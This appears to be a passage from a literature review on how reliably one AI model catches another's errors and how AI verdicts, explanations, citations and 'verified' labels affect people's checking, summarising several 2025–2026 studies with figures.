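Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each model's error rate to 10% lowers it to 4.2%. In this example, improving accuracy therefore helps more than increasing diversity.

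Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same with 15 open models. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of measuring the models' judgments, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, not their written answers. Neither model had written the claims, and errors might overlap more when one model checks another's work.

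*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. A more accurate checker will usually miss fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors it misses may be ones the writing model also makes.

A different model seems more useful as a reviewer when the task is to find errors in a long document. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from a third developer, did no better than Opus.

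Even very different checkers can make the same errors if they rely on the same source. In the study of misattributed numbers, for example, the model verifier received only the matches that the strict checker selected.

A developer who doesn't know the right answers can still find some of a checker's errors by asking it about pairs of opposite claims. If a checker accepts both "attacks became more frequent" and "attacks became less frequent" for the same trial, at least one verdict is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to put a lower bound on how often two models share an error. The method doesn't detect a checker that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

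### Do people check less when they see a label?

*Verified, not generated* (2026) examines students' use of AI-written course materials that an expert had checked. The students' accounts suggest that they relied on the "verified" label instead of checking the materials themselves. This was reasonable, since they knew the tutor who had done the work. The paper warns that such a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory, for instance because the amount of AI-written material has grown faster than the time for reviewing it. It recommends recording what someone checked, who did it and when.

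Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how an AI checker's verdicts affected people's accuracy. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of the checker's output. The main results cover 280 difficult sentences, on which the checker was right only about 60% of the time.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than people without help. The verdict alone had no statistically significant effect in these cases. Search results and quoted evidence without a verdict worked best. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

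These results suggest that a literature review should show the relevant passage beside each citation instead of only a tick. The experiment measured accuracy, not how much people checked, and it used sentences on which the AI had low confidence. A verdict from a more reliable checker might do more good than harm.

Other studies suggest that the kind of help people get affects how they handle errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents were less likely to notice errors when they saw a model's explanation. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources. This may be because explanations make checking seem unnecessary, while citations remind readers that they can check.

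A "verified" label may not change whether some people check an output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answers. Some checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default.

Experience can also change which kind of help works. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test after the workers had practised, showing the evidence alone no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made the workers less accurate overall than they were without help.
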